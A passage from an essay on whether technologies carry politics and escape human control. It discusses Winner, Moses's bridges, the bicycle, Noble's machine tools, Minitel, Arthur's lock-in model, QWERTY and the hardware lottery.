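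A technical arrangement can also favour one group without anyone plotting it. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester from the late 1940s onwards. It cuts the plants, shakes off the fruit and, in later models, sorts it electronically. Because the machine handles the fruit roughly, plant breeders produced tougher tomatoes, which Winner says were also less tasty. The harvester cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton, but at more than $50,000 each it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while production rose. By the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Farm workers and others sued the university, arguing that it had spent public money on research that benefited a few private interests. The university replied that this argument would rule out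 all research with any practical use.

The harvester was probably not the only cause. At the end of 1964 the United States ended the bracero programme, which had brought Mexican labourers to Californian farms, so growers had another strong reason to mechanise. But the end of the programme doesn't explain why the available machine suited only large farms. Winner blames a long-standing bias in agricultural research towards big producers, and two scholars who studied the controversy concluded that the inventors had not wanted to concentrate the industry. This explanation falls between blaming the technical system and blaming an identifiable interest. Large growers benefited from the machine without having to conspire for it, because research already tended to serve them.

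Winner uses the atom bomb as his example of a technology that requires a form of authority. Because the bomb is so lethal, he argues, any state that has one, whether a democracy or a dictatorship, must keep it under a centralised and rigid chain of command. His claim is about relations among the people who handle the technology, which he calls internal conditions. It does not imply that a country with nuclear weapons must become authoritarian, though he warns democracies to stop the habits of the bomb's managers from spreading.

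Plutonium concerns external conditions, meaning those in the wider society. If power companies recycled plutonium as fuel, thieves or terrorists might steal some. The legal scholar Russell Ayres expected that governments would then feel compelled to spy on workers and citizens. After a theft, he expected the case for "literally turning the country upside down" to be overwhelming. France has used recycled plutonium in its power reactors since 1987 and remains a democracy, so the fuel does not make authoritarian government unavoidable. It may still create pressure for more surveillance, which is closer to what Winner means when he says nothing is required "in an absolute sense".

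The weaker relation, strong compatibility, covers many more cases. Advocates of solar power say that it suits local democracy because communities can own and understand small installations, but they do not say that it requires democracy. Winner thinks the effects of solar power will depend on how people build and organise it. He leaves open whether railways and refineries require managerial hierarchies or merely work well with them. The business historian Alfred Chandler saw little room for alternatives, while others pointed to self-managing teams in Swedish car plants. The question is difficult partly because "required" usually means required for running the system in a certain way. Someone who thinks workers have a right to share in decisions might accept a slower railway, but Winner says that in practice people dismiss that view as impractical.

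### The dispute over the bridges

The essay's most famous and most disputed example concerns Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building for decades from the 1920s. Winner reports that some 200 overpasses on Long Island had as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb because Moses wanted to keep twelve-foot-tall buses off his parkways. Poor and black New Yorkers, who normally used public transport, would find it hard to reach his park at Jones Beach. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, which adds that Moses vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

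The sociologist Bernward Joerges finds the evidence thin. *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) traces the claim about motive to two interviews by Caro, one with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and one with Lee Koppelman, a planner who measured the bridges decades later and inferred the motive from their height. Visitors could reach the beaches by other roads. American parkways already generally excluded buses and lorries, under a rule dating from the days of carriages, and higher bridges would have cost much more. Joerges calls Moses a "structural racist" whose policies left racial inequality as it was, but says that Moses never pursued explicitly racist schemes.

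Later measurements support Caro on one point, that Moses's bridges were unusually low. In *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, Campanella (2017) compared 20 bridges on the Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period and found that Moses's were substantially lower, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives his average for the eastbound side as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet. The general ban on buses does not explain the height, since other parkways had the same ban and higher bridges. A planner might build low bridges because he feared that a successor would lift the ban, or simply because he liked how they looked.

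The effect is as uncertain as the motive. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that defends Moses against the charge, cites a 1937 timetable with daily buses from Flushing, in Queens, to Jones Beach. It also argues that low bridges would have kept out mostly working-class whites at that time. These points weaken the story about race but not Winner's thesis, which requires only that a design favour some people over others. The French sociologist Bruno Latour doubts that anyone can read a designer's intentions from a design. In Domus' *Bruno Latour* (2022), he points out that the low bridges openly kept out lorries, and he regards the claim about buses full of black passengers as ideology.

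Shapiro's testimony and the bridges' unusual heights make the motive plausible but don't prove it, and the bridges probably made the trip to the beach harder rather than impossible. Other cases are better evidence that artifacts have politics. McCormick's machines are a better example of intent, if Ozanne's account is right. For effects without intent, Winner has a stronger example in the buses, pavements and buildings that shut many disabled people out of public life until campaigners won changes in the 1970s. He attributes these designs mostly to neglect.

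In *Scams Cannot be Busted*, a reply to two sociologists who had called the bridges story an urban legend, Joerges (1999) doubts Winner's claim for any artifact, so better examples would not satisfy him. He thinks the power of things comes from the words of those who speak for them rather than from their material form. The disagreement is part of a wider quarrel between Winner and social constructivists, whom Winner had attacked in 1993. Disabled access is a hard case for Joerges, because a flight of steps stops a wheelchair whatever anyone says about it. He could answer that it took speeches and building codes to make the steps count as an injustice. That seems right, but it explains how people came to remove the steps, not why the steps were an obstacle.

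### Technology as legislation

If designs can settle who may go where and who keeps a job, they function partly as laws. Winner compares innovations to legislative acts because both set up a framework for public life that may last for generations. People are freest to choose when they first introduce a technology, and they lose that freedom as money, equipment and habits build up around their choice. Winner had gone further in the 1977 book, writing that technology is legislation. He contrasted this view with the usual approach, in which governments write rules to reduce a technology's risks and share out its costs but leave its basic design alone.

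The comparison is imperfect. A law has an author, a date and a known procedure for repeal. It also works by command, whereas a road system mostly works by making other ways of travelling slow or expensive. These differences arguably strengthen Winner's complaint, because citizens know whom to vote against when they dislike a law but may not know how to start changing a town built for cars.

Winner calls the way people accept this adaptation "somnambulism (rather than determinism)". He compares modern citizens to imagined American founders who slept silently through the constitutional convention of 1787. This is an exaggeration, because he wrote during fierce public arguments about nuclear reactors, pesticides and supersonic aircraft, and the Californian farm workers took their objections to court. His charge is fairer when applied to older technologies. He says researchers study the newest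 inventions and take those of earlier decades for granted. After almost thirty years of television, social scientists were only beginning to ask what it did to children.

This diagnosis leaves more room for hope than Ellul's because sleepwalkers can wake up. Winner says that different political ideals call for different technologies and that people could choose accordingly. But waking up may not be enough, depending on why people adopt a technology. A government that had openly debated a new weapon and understood its likely effects might still build it because a rival was doing so.

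## Do social choices lie behind apparent technical necessity?

Ellul and Winner mostly begin with technologies that already work and ask what they require of people. Social constructivists begin earlier, when several designs are competing and people still disagree about what the technology is for. They hold that social groups and their conflicts determine what form a technology takes and what counts as working. If they are right, some requirements that look technical are past decisions that people no longer notice.

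### How the bicycle got its shape

The best-known example is the bicycle, which Pinch and Bijker (1984) discussed in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*. They applied to machines a rule from the sociology of science that researchers should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. Under this rule, a historian can't explain a design's success by saying that it worked better, because people at the time disagreed about what that meant.

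A researcher using their method first looks for the relevant social groups, each made up of people who attach the same meaning to an artefact. The researcher then shows that these groups understood the artefact differently, which is called interpretive flexibility, so that a fault for one group could be a merit for another. Next, the researcher explains closure, the process by which the argument ends and one design comes to seem the only sensible one.

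In the 1870s the usual bicycle was the high-wheeled Ordinary, or penny-farthing. There was a sound engineering reason for its shape, provided the rider wanted to go fast. The pedals turned the front wheel directly, without a chain, so one turn carried the rider only as far as the wheel's circumference, and a larger wheel went farther. Scientific American (1973) gives the largest wheels a diameter of 60 inches, which works out at nearly 16 feet per turn, about as far as a modern bicycle goes with its chain. Athletic young men wanted speed, and they also enjoyed showing off. Women and older men were more concerned about falling, and for them the high wheel was a defect. Women also faced disapproval. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that cycling was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way of getting to church. Pinch and Bijker also count "anti-cyclists" as a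 relevant group, since some of them threw stones at riders or thrust sticks into their wheels.

Manufacturers tried several ways at once to make the Ordinary, or penny-farthing, safer, including the Xtraordinary of 1878 and the Facile of 1879. Later histories tend to treat such machines as oddities and give an important place to Lawson's Bicyclette, which looks more like an ancestor of the modern bicycle. But the Bicyclette failed commercially, while some of the oddities went into commercial production. Pinch and Bijker conclude that the development from the Ordinary to the modern bicycle looks like a straight line only in hindsight.

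The air tyre helped to end the argument over bicycle design. John Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration, but *The Social Construction*, a set of university notes on the case, records that few people liked it at first. It was ugly and awkward to engineer, and sporting cyclists did not care about vibration. They accepted it when they found that it made them faster. This is closure by redefining the problem, in this case from vibration to speed. Closure can also be rhetorical, as when manufacturers simply advertise that a bicycle is now safe. After 1898, people took the air tyre and the diamond-shaped frame for granted.

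Physical facts matter more in the bicycle's history than the method suggests. In 1890 one rider on air tyres won all the National Cyclists' Union's championships for safety bicycles, and by 1893 the Union had given up its races for Ordinaries. Racing cyclists had chosen to judge tyres by speed, but they could not choose which tyre was fastest. The cycling historian Nick Clayton later criticised Pinch and Bijker for relying on unreliable secondary accounts. The bicycle may also be an easy case for constructivists, because countries were under little military pressure to choose the most effective design.

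### Two ways to automate a machine tool

In *Social Choice in Machine Design*, the historian David Noble (1979) studied a case with much higher stakes, the automation of machine tools such as lathes and milling machines, which cut metal into parts. These tools usually make small batches of many different parts, so an automatic version had to be easy to instruct. After the Second World War, engineers could already make a machine follow signals from a tape, but getting the instructions onto the tape was harder.

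General Electric and a smaller firm, Gisholt, developed one solution, record-playback, in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part by hand while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on tape, and playing back the tape then produced identical parts. With the other solution, numerical control, a programmer used the engineering drawing to describe the cutting tool's path mathematically, then turned that description into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. John Parsons, a subcontractor who made helicopter rotor blades, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a working machine in 1952.

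For simpler work, record-playback was as accurate as numerical control, needed no computer or mathematician, and let the machinist correct errors before production began. Noble thinks it would have suited small workshops perfectly, but they never saw it. Larger firms that attended General Electric's demonstrations showed little interest. One visitor said, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." A consulting engineer who worked on both systems told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in charge of speeds and output, whereas numerical control gave that power to management.

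Noble connects this preference with a long conflict. Machinists had always been able to slow down their work, a practice called pacing, because only they knew how to run the machines. Frederick Taylor's scientific management was partly an attempt to stop them. In 1946 machinists led the largest strike in General Electric's history, and soon afterwards the company secretly began its automation project. Parsons also kept his plans from the union in his own shop. Noble adds that engineers distrusted human judgement as a source of error, which he thinks reflected their employers' distrust of labour.

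The air force, by contrast, wanted complicated parts for fast new aircraft. Between 1949 and 1959 the military spent at least $62 million on numerical control. In 1955 promoters of the technology persuaded the air force to change an order for other machine tools to numerically controlled ones, though the only complete example was still in the MIT laboratory. The air force then agreed to buy, install and maintain more than 100 of them in its contractors' factories. It also pushed for a single programming language, APT, which was flexible but needed large computers and skilled programmers. Noble argues that this delayed simpler languages by a decade and shut firms that could not afford APT out of military work.

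### What Noble's evidence leaves open

Noble concedes that record-playback could not make the most complex parts the air force wanted. Record-playback was also expected to save less on the fixtures and templates that machinists used to hold and guide their work. With the air force paying, numerical control would probably have won even if every machinist had been obedient. The wish for control and the technical requirements favoured the same machine, so we can't tell from this case alone how much each contributed.

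A comparison with Britain suggests that the money was very important. Hamilton (1997) describes four British projects of the mid-1950s to develop automatic controllers for machine tools. Their makers abandoned all four because the expected market failed to appear. British managers presumably wanted control over their machinists too, but that was not enough to create a market. In addition, Noble's best quotations about control come from interviews held about three decades after the event, when the people he asked knew which system had won.

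Noble's evidence about how firms used the machines is stronger. In a Connecticut plant, he asked two managers why the operators could not write the simpler programs themselves. They said first that operators would have to know how to set the machine's speeds, and then that operators would not understand the programming language. Noble pointed out that operators already set the speeds and could often read the tapes. One of the managers finally admitted that they did not want operators to write the programs.

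Noble also compares a General Electric plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, with a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway. The two factories were about the same size and used the same types of computer-controlled machines to make similar products. Operators at Lynn could not edit the programs, so a fault on the night shift could leave a machine idle until the programmers returned. Operators at Kongsberg edited programs routinely, and their union had a representative to check new computer systems for features that could monitor workers. Record-playback and subsidies don't explain this difference, because both factories used the same types of machines. Efficiency doesn't explain it either, because the rule at Lynn reduced output.

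American managers did not get everything they wanted either. The machines needed constant attention from people who understood metal, so managers who had put unskilled workers on them soon had to upgrade the job. Operators also kept controlling the pace of work, often by setting the speed dial at 70 or 80 per cent. The consequences for small firms may have been temporary. Noble later published a longer account in his book *Forces of Production*, which Kuttner and Fallows discussed in the letters pages of the *New York Review of Books*. Kuttner, the president of a tool company, wrote that aerospace firms had fewer than 10 per cent of the installed numerically controlled machines and that small workshops had become the main users. Fallows admired the history but doubted that automation almost inevitably takes skill away from workers.

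### Minitel and the choice among workable designs

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *Democratic Rationalization*, argues that the people who run technical systems have more say over daily life than elected governments do. He rejects determinism because, he says, technical criteria usually leave several workable designs open. People choose among these according to their interests and values, and engineers write the choice into standards. Later generations learn the standards as part of engineering and forget the choice behind them. For example, American reformers proposed safety rules for steamboat boilers in 1816, but Congress did not pass an effective law until 1852, after explosions had killed thousands of people. Although cheap, dangerous boilers had also worked, engineers today do not regard a safe boiler as a political compromise.

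Stricter criteria leave fewer designs to choose from. If a customer insists on parts that only numerical control can make, just one design remains. This does not refute Feenberg, because somebody still had to write the specification, but we then have to ask why the customer wanted those parts.

Feenberg's most detailed example is Teletel, the French network that people reached through a small terminal called the Minitel. In 1978 two civil servants, Simon Nora and Alain Minc, recommended a national service that would accustom the public to computers and give French industry a protected market for terminals. The telephone company then gave away terminals, starting with 4,000 in 1981 and reaching more than five million ten years later. The official purpose was to deliver information, but Feenberg recounts in *From Information to Communication* that subscribers looked up telephone numbers and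 made little use of the other data.

In 1982 hackers altered one information service's technical support facility so that users could message each other. The operators barely resisted and made a fortune. Other firms copied them, and many offered erotic conversation under pseudonyms. In the summer of 1985 so many people were moving between these services that the national data network crashed, cutting off banks and government agencies. By 1987 messaging accounted for 40 per cent of domestic traffic hours, though only a minority of subscribers used it. During a national strike in 1986, students coordinated their actions through the newspaper *Libération*'s messaging service.

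Teletel used equipment that other countries also had. Britain had introduced a similar system, Prestel, three years earlier, but users had to buy an expensive decoder for their television sets, and Prestel had only 76,000 subscribers after five years. As Feenberg argues, the two systems fared differently because of decisions about who would pay for the terminals and who could offer services. This case is good evidence that a technology's makers do not permanently settle its purpose.

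It is less clear that Minitel shows people in control. Feenberg writes that no single group in French society would willingly have aimed at the result. The officials wanted an information service, the press wanted to protect its advertising, and the users wanted company. Together they produced something none of them had planned, which is close to what Winner calls technological drift. The French could change what their network was for, but that did not protect it from the World Wide Web, and France Télécom closed it in 2012.

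### Capital, and the word "technology"

Marxists object that constructivists spend too much time on the views of different groups and too little on why some groups have the money. They argue that owners seeking profit drive technical change, and that talk of autonomous technique hides this. McCormick's moulding machines and the tomato harvester fit this account well. Numerical control fits it less well, because many firms would not have found it profitable without public money. Noble says that many users went bankrupt after believing what salesmen told them.

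In a footnote, Noble rejects the view that managers wanted control only as a means to profit. He argues that this view would erase the difference between a machine that raises output per hour and one that merely breaks workers' resistance, since both look the same on a balance sheet. That is a good reason to distinguish the two when describing a machine's effects, but it doesn't show which one the managers intended.

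The Soviet Union is a better test of the Marxist claim. It abolished private ownership of large industry, yet Lenin called in 1918 for Taylor's system to be studied and taught, and Soviet planners built giant factories on American models. If capitalism alone explained strict managerial control, a state without capitalists should have developed a different kind of factory. Marxists can reply that the Soviet Union was competing with capitalist states and had to match them. Kongsberg was also state-owned, but it had a powerful independent union, and Noble gives the union much of the credit for what operators could do there. This suggests that workers' bargaining power matters more than who owns the factory, though two cases aren't enough to establish it.

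The objection is also more compatible with Ellul's account than it first appears. Karl Marx himself wrote that competition imposes the laws of capitalist production on each capitalist from outside. A factory owner who dislikes a new machine may have to buy it or go out of business. If so, the pressure comes from the market rather than from technique, but it is still impersonal, which gives less support to Melman's view that people are captives only of other people. The remedy is different, though, because a society can change its laws on property and competition without giving up its machines.

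Leo Marx blamed the word "technology" itself for some of the confusion. The word is recent in this sense, and MIT's name helped make it familiar. He thought it filled a gap, because the older phrase "mechanic arts" suited a workshop but not a railway, which included companies, investors and a trained workforce as well as engines. The new word covered all of these, but it made people think mainly of the engines. In the passage Schneider reproduces, Marx says the concept has acquired a "thing-like autonomy" and relieves citizens of the burden of making decisions. Schneider sees the same habit in his students and advises them to name the particular device or system instead of using the word.

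This is good advice, and it works as a rough test of whether the word "technology" obscures someone's choice. "Technology took control away from machinists" is clearer when rewritten as a sentence about the air force, some engineers and a number of managers. But in the case of the reindeer herders who took up snowmobiles, naming every herder and dealer does not reveal anyone who chose the unequal society that followed.

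### Winner's reply

Winner accepted part of the constructivist case. In his essay on artifacts, he wrote that people who ignore the social forces shaping technology "have not gotten very far", and he used Noble's machine tools as an example. But he thought that, taken literally, the idea implied that technical things do not matter at all. He also thought it was comfortable for social scientists, who could keep using their usual theories of power without learning anything new from the machines.

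He developed the criticism in a 1991 lecture in Puerto Rico, which Aibar (1996), in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, recalls as "somewhat provocative", and then in the article *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993). He praised constructivists for their careful case studies but complained that they explain where a technology comes from and pay almost no attention to what it does to people. Herlihy's *Bicycle*, for example, describes how women took to the new low machines in vast numbers in the 1890s and forced reforms in the strict Victorian dress code. A study that ends when the bicycle's design settles will miss most of these effects.

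Winner also asked who decides which groups are relevant. Pinch and Bijker included women and anti-cyclists as well as manufacturers and customers, but the method for finding groups can still miss people. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, a summary of Bijker's later version of the method, advises researchers to look for people who mention the artefact in the same way. People who don't know about a machine can't mention it. The machinists in Parsons's shop had much to lose from numerical control, but Parsons kept it from their union, so a researcher applying this advice to 1949 would leave them out. Noble found them because he already believed that conflict between workers and employers was important.

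Constructivists have a partial answer. According to *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, the original method had another stage, in which the researcher connects the closure of a dispute with its wider social setting. Inequality and exclusion belong in that stage. But *The Social Construction of Technology*, a later critique, had to draw on political economy and the sociology of organisations to explain how social structures influence design.

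Winner also argued that constructivists avoid judging whether a technology is good or bad, and that by studying the immediate aims of particular groups they overlook slower processes, such as reverse adaptation, that no group intends. The second criticism fairly describes what constructivists study, but Winner still needs separate evidence that such processes exist.

### Which claims does this damage?

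The case studies weaken the idea of succession most, because neither the bicycle nor the automatic machine tool developed along a single line set by earlier technology. Earlier technology did supply the options, since both record-playback and numerical control depended on wartime measuring and control devices. The case studies are also better evidence of which design people chose than of whether they would have had some such design anyway. Machine tools, for example, became automatic in both Norway and Massachusetts. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has suggested that constructivists and determinists may both be right, at different scales of analysis.

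The claim about reshaping survives in a weaker form. Noble's argument depends on it, because nobody would have cared which system the managers chose if the choice had made no difference on the shop floor. But Lynn and Kongsberg show that the same kind of machine can have different effects where workers have different amounts of power. Anyone who claims that a device has a particular effect on society therefore has to specify the conditions.

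Almost none of the evidence addresses whether people adjust to technology. Minitel's users adapted the system to their own purposes, and racing cyclists found a new use for Dunlop's tyre, but these examples don't refute Winner, who never claimed that reverse adaptation was universal. None of the studies measured what people wanted before and after they had used a technology for some years.

Whether control was lost depends on whose control is meant. Noble shows that machinists and small firms lost influence to identifiable people, which supports Melman. But he does not show that those people could control the system as a whole. The managers did not get the obedient workforce they had hoped for, and the air force was responding to a military rival. The choice of APT also became harder to reverse as firms trained programmers and bought computers to run it, an example of the momentum large systems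 can acquire. Several aircraft companies already had simpler languages that suited their needs, but their senior managers, who wanted air force contracts, made them give these up.

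## How can a technology's early lead become self-reinforcing?

Each aircraft company that trained its programmers in APT gave the next company one more reason to use the language. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption: a technology becomes more valuable as more people use it. This can happen because makers improve the technology with experience, or because users benefit directly from one another. *Path Dependence*, an introduction to the subject, points out that a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it.

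The economist Brian Arthur modelled this process in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. He published the best-known version in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

### Arthur's model

Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace one that is wearing out. People arrive one at a time, each has to choose, and nobody switches afterwards. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose that people value the technology they prefer at 10 and the other at 8, and that each earlier user of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. If *a* people have already chosen A and *b* have chosen B, the next person faces these values:

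| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who prefers A | 10 + 0.5*a* | 8 + 0.5*b* |
| Someone who prefers B | 8 + 0.5*a* | 10 + 0.5*b* |

Someone who prefers B will choose A only if 8 + 0.5*a* is greater than 10 + 0.5*b*, which means A must lead by more than 4 users. If A leads by exactly 4, the two are worth the same to that person, and we assume people follow their own preference when there is a tie. Once A leads by 5, every new user chooses A, which widens the lead. The market is then locked in to A, because nobody who arrives later has a reason to choose B. The market locks in to B in the same way if B gets 5 ahead.

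Until then, each new adopter is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. If the lead is *k*, the next adopter changes it to *k* + 1 or *k* − 1, and the average of (*k* + 1)² and (*k* − 1)² is *k*² + 1, so the square of the lead grows by one per adopter on average. At lock-in the lead is 5 or −5 and its square is 25. A market that starts level therefore takes 25 adopters on average to lock in, though one in sixteen does so after only five.

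A's chance of winning depends on its starting lead. Rises and falls in the lead cancel out on average, so the average final lead equals the starting lead. If A wins with probability *p*, its average final lead is 5*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 5. If A starts level, 10*p* − 5 must equal 0, so *p* is 50 per cent. If A starts 2 ahead, it must equal 2, so *p* is 70 per cent.

The exact figures depend on the rule for ties. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a set of notes that treats the process as a random walk, settles ties at random. With that rule, the average falls to just under 20 adopters, and a head start of 2 gives A a 73 per cent chance.

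In this example neither outcome is better overall, because the two groups are the same size. But increasing returns can also settle a market on the worse technology, even without chance. Suppose everyone initially values A at 10 and B at 8, but each user of A adds 0.5 to its value and each user of B adds 1. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone else. After 20 adoptions, A is worth 20 to the next person. B would have been worth 28 if those 20 people had chosen it, but since nobody did, it is still worth 8. Each person chose sensibly, yet everyone after the fifth would have done better if everyone had chosen B from the start. A small subsidy will not help, because the next person would need more than 12 to switch.

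This happens only if the gains from adoption are large enough. In the first example, if other users could never add more than 1.5 to a technology's value, they could not outweigh a preference worth 2, and A and B would share the market. Some technologies also become less attractive as they spread. Arthur gives the example of hydroelectric power, which costs more once engineers have used the best sites for dams.

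He also assumed that people cannot delay their choice, that they do not look ahead, and that no company owns either technology. Relaxing these assumptions could weaken lock-in, because the owner of a technology that has fallen behind can cut its price or pay for training. But it could also strengthen lock-in, because people who look ahead may adopt whichever technology they expect to win.

### The QWERTY dispute

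Arthur said no one had yet shown whether real economies behave like his model. The economic historian Paul David gave the most famous possible example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, began with an alphabetical keyboard and rearranged the letters to stop the typebars, the metal arms that printed them, from jamming. Remington started making his machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States probably had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and competitors were bringing out machines that could not jam in this way. Some had keyboards whose middle row held the letters DHIATENSOR, which can spell over 70 per cent of English words.

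When touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, people learned it on Remington's QWERTY layout. Employers then wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout they would find in offices. Because manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply and typists could not easily change their habits, from the mid-1890s the main rival firms began to offer QWERTY too. David writes that it paid to adapt machines to people's habits. This looks like the opposite of Winner's reverse adaptation, but the habits had come from an earlier machine.

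David also argued that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". His evidence was the keyboard that August Dvorak, an education professor, and W. L. Dealey designed in the 1930s. He cited wartime experiments in which the US Navy found that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this claim in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). *Typing Errors*, their 1996 article in Reason, describes the Navy's 1944 trial, in which 14 typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards for two hours a day. After 83 hours, their average speed had risen by 75 per cent, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists had extra training on QWERTY and improved by 28 per cent, from 29 words a minute.

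The comparison was unfair. For the Dvorak group, the report used each typist's first and last test. For the QWERTY group, it averaged the first four tests and the last four, so some of the early improvement counted as part of the starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that this alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. The report also doesn't explain how the typists were chosen. According to Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard, ran the trial himself.

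Strong ran his own trial for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, in 1956. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old speed. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. Strong concluded that the government should give its typists more practice on QWERTY. According to an article republished by the Independent Institute, his finding ended a growing interest in Dvorak among companies and government agencies.

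Liebowitz and Margolis infer that QWERTY won on its merits. Their criticism of the Navy trial is convincing, but this conclusion goes further than Strong's evidence. He tested whether retraining is worthwhile for people who already type, not which layout a beginner should learn. Other research suggests that Dvorak has a small advantage, which Norman and Fisher put at about 5 per cent in *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use*. At that rate, a typist who spends 100 hours retraining needs at least 2,000 hours of typing, about a year of full-time work, to make up the lost time. Many employers would sensibly refuse to pay for that, even if new typists would be slightly better off had Dvorak become the standard.

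In his reply, *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), David argued that path dependence requires only that several stable outcomes were possible and that people settled on one of them for reasons unrelated to what is now at stake. The outcome need not be bad. He also thought it circular to argue that QWERTY must be efficient because firms would otherwise have replaced it, since this assumes that markets correct their own failures. Both points seem right. But in his 1985 article he had called QWERTY the wrong system, and a theory that markets can settle on an inferior system doesn't show that they did so with QWERTY.

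*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) argues that QWERTY was close to the best possible layout for Sholes's typewriter. Typebars that hung next to each other were the most likely to jam, so he needed neighbouring bars to carry letters that rarely occur together. In the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, letters on neighbouring bars follow one another 146 times with QWERTY, but would do so 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout on the same machine.

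Sholes therefore chose the layout deliberately in the 1870s, but his reasons don't explain why people still use it on keyboards without typebars. Galbraith and Kay suggest reasons for its survival other than path dependence. Kay had earlier sided with David, in *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011).

QWERTY is probably a real case of path dependence, but a poor example of a market stuck with something much worse. Laboratory evidence for that kind of failure is also lacking. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan reported in 2009 finding no lasting attachment to an inferior product in their experimental markets. However, people in a laboratory have not spent years learning a skill they would have to give up.

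### Momentum in electric power

The people in Arthur's model make one choice and then leave, but those in Thomas Hughes's history of electricity supply, *Networks of Power* (1983), stay and defend what they have built. Hughes thought large systems acquire "technological momentum", which makes them hard to stop or redirect. A utility that has borrowed money for a power station needs customers to keep buying electricity for decades. Its engineers' skills are worth most inside the system, and turbine makers depend on its orders. Regulators have built their rules and careers around such utilities. All these groups have something to lose from radical change, so they tend to resist it even without a common plan.

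Hughes's account of direct and alternating current shows how invested capital affects design. Thomas Edison's early power stations supplied direct current, which could not travel economically for much more than a mile. Alternating current could go much farther, and by the 1890s it was clearly the better choice for new long-distance systems. But companies did not want to scrap the networks they had already paid for, so engineers developed rotary converters, which let the old networks draw power from the new stations. Some buildings in Manhattan were still receiving direct current from the local utility in 2007.

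Electricity systems were much easier to shape when they were new. By the First World War, one company under Samuel Insull dominated supply in Chicago and ran a few very large stations. London had about 65 utilities using ten frequencies, largely because its local governments wanted to keep control of their own supply. Engineers in both cities knew how to build large, unified systems, so technical knowledge does not explain the difference.

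Hughes used this contrast between young and old systems to reconcile social constructivism with determinism. He thought social constructivists were mostly right about systems that are still forming, while determinists came closer to the truth about mature ones. Noble's example of machine tools fits this view fairly well, since the choice between record-playback and numerical control was more open in 1947 than after the air force had equipped its contractors.

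Momentum is a less precise idea than lock-in. Hughes gives no threshold comparable to Arthur's lead of 5, so it is hard to say in advance when a system has become too big to redirect. Even a mature system can change if enough of its surroundings change. American utilities had been regional monopolies for decades when Congress required them in 1978 to buy power from certain independent producers, which helped open the industry to competition.

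### The hardware lottery

A more recent example comes from computing. In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker, then at Google, wrote that a research idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network, a program that learns by adjusting large tables of numbers. Researchers had worked out the basic training method by the 1980s, but training consists mostly of multiplying those tables together, which ordinary processors did slowly.

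Training a neural network takes a huge number of multiplications, and graphics chips, which companies had developed mainly for video games, could do many of them at once. In 2012 a team at Google trained a network with a billion adjustable numbers on 1,000 machines with ordinary processors. The next year, other researchers trained a network of that size in a couple of days on three machines with graphics chips.

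After this success, chip makers added circuits designed for this kind of multiplication, and programmers wrote software to use them. Ideas that relied on it became easier to test, which put other ideas at a disadvantage. Hooker mentions capsule networks, an alternative design that engineers at Google had found difficult to run efficiently on existing chips. Investment in data centres built around such chips now adds to the advantage.

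Later developments partly support her argument. The dominant design for language models, the transformer, relies heavily on the multiplication that graphics chips do well. Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced a prominent alternative, Mamba, in 2023. When they revised it the following year, they accepted a slightly less flexible form because the chips could run it faster. In 2025 the chip maker Nvidia released Nemotron-H, a family of models that replaces most of the transformer's characteristic layers with Mamba layers. The transformer's lead did not keep Mamba from being adopted, but Mamba's designers had first adapted it to the existing hardware. Models can also influence chip design. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper that explained how it had designed a model around the limits of its Nvidia chips and recommended changes to future hardware.

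Showing that hardware has steered research is much easier than showing that it has kept out better ideas, because nobody knows how the neglected ideas would have performed on chips made for them. The word "lottery" also leaves out some deliberate planning. Nvidia released software for general-purpose computing on its graphics chips in 2007, several years before neural networks made it so valuable.

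### Persistence without purpose

In all these cases, a technology can persist without having any purpose of its own. When A leads by 5 in Arthur's model, the next person's choice is as predictable as Ellul thought technical choices were. But that person chooses A because it happened to get ahead, and A may not be the most efficient technology. If the same people had arrived in a different order, they might all have chosen B just as automatically.

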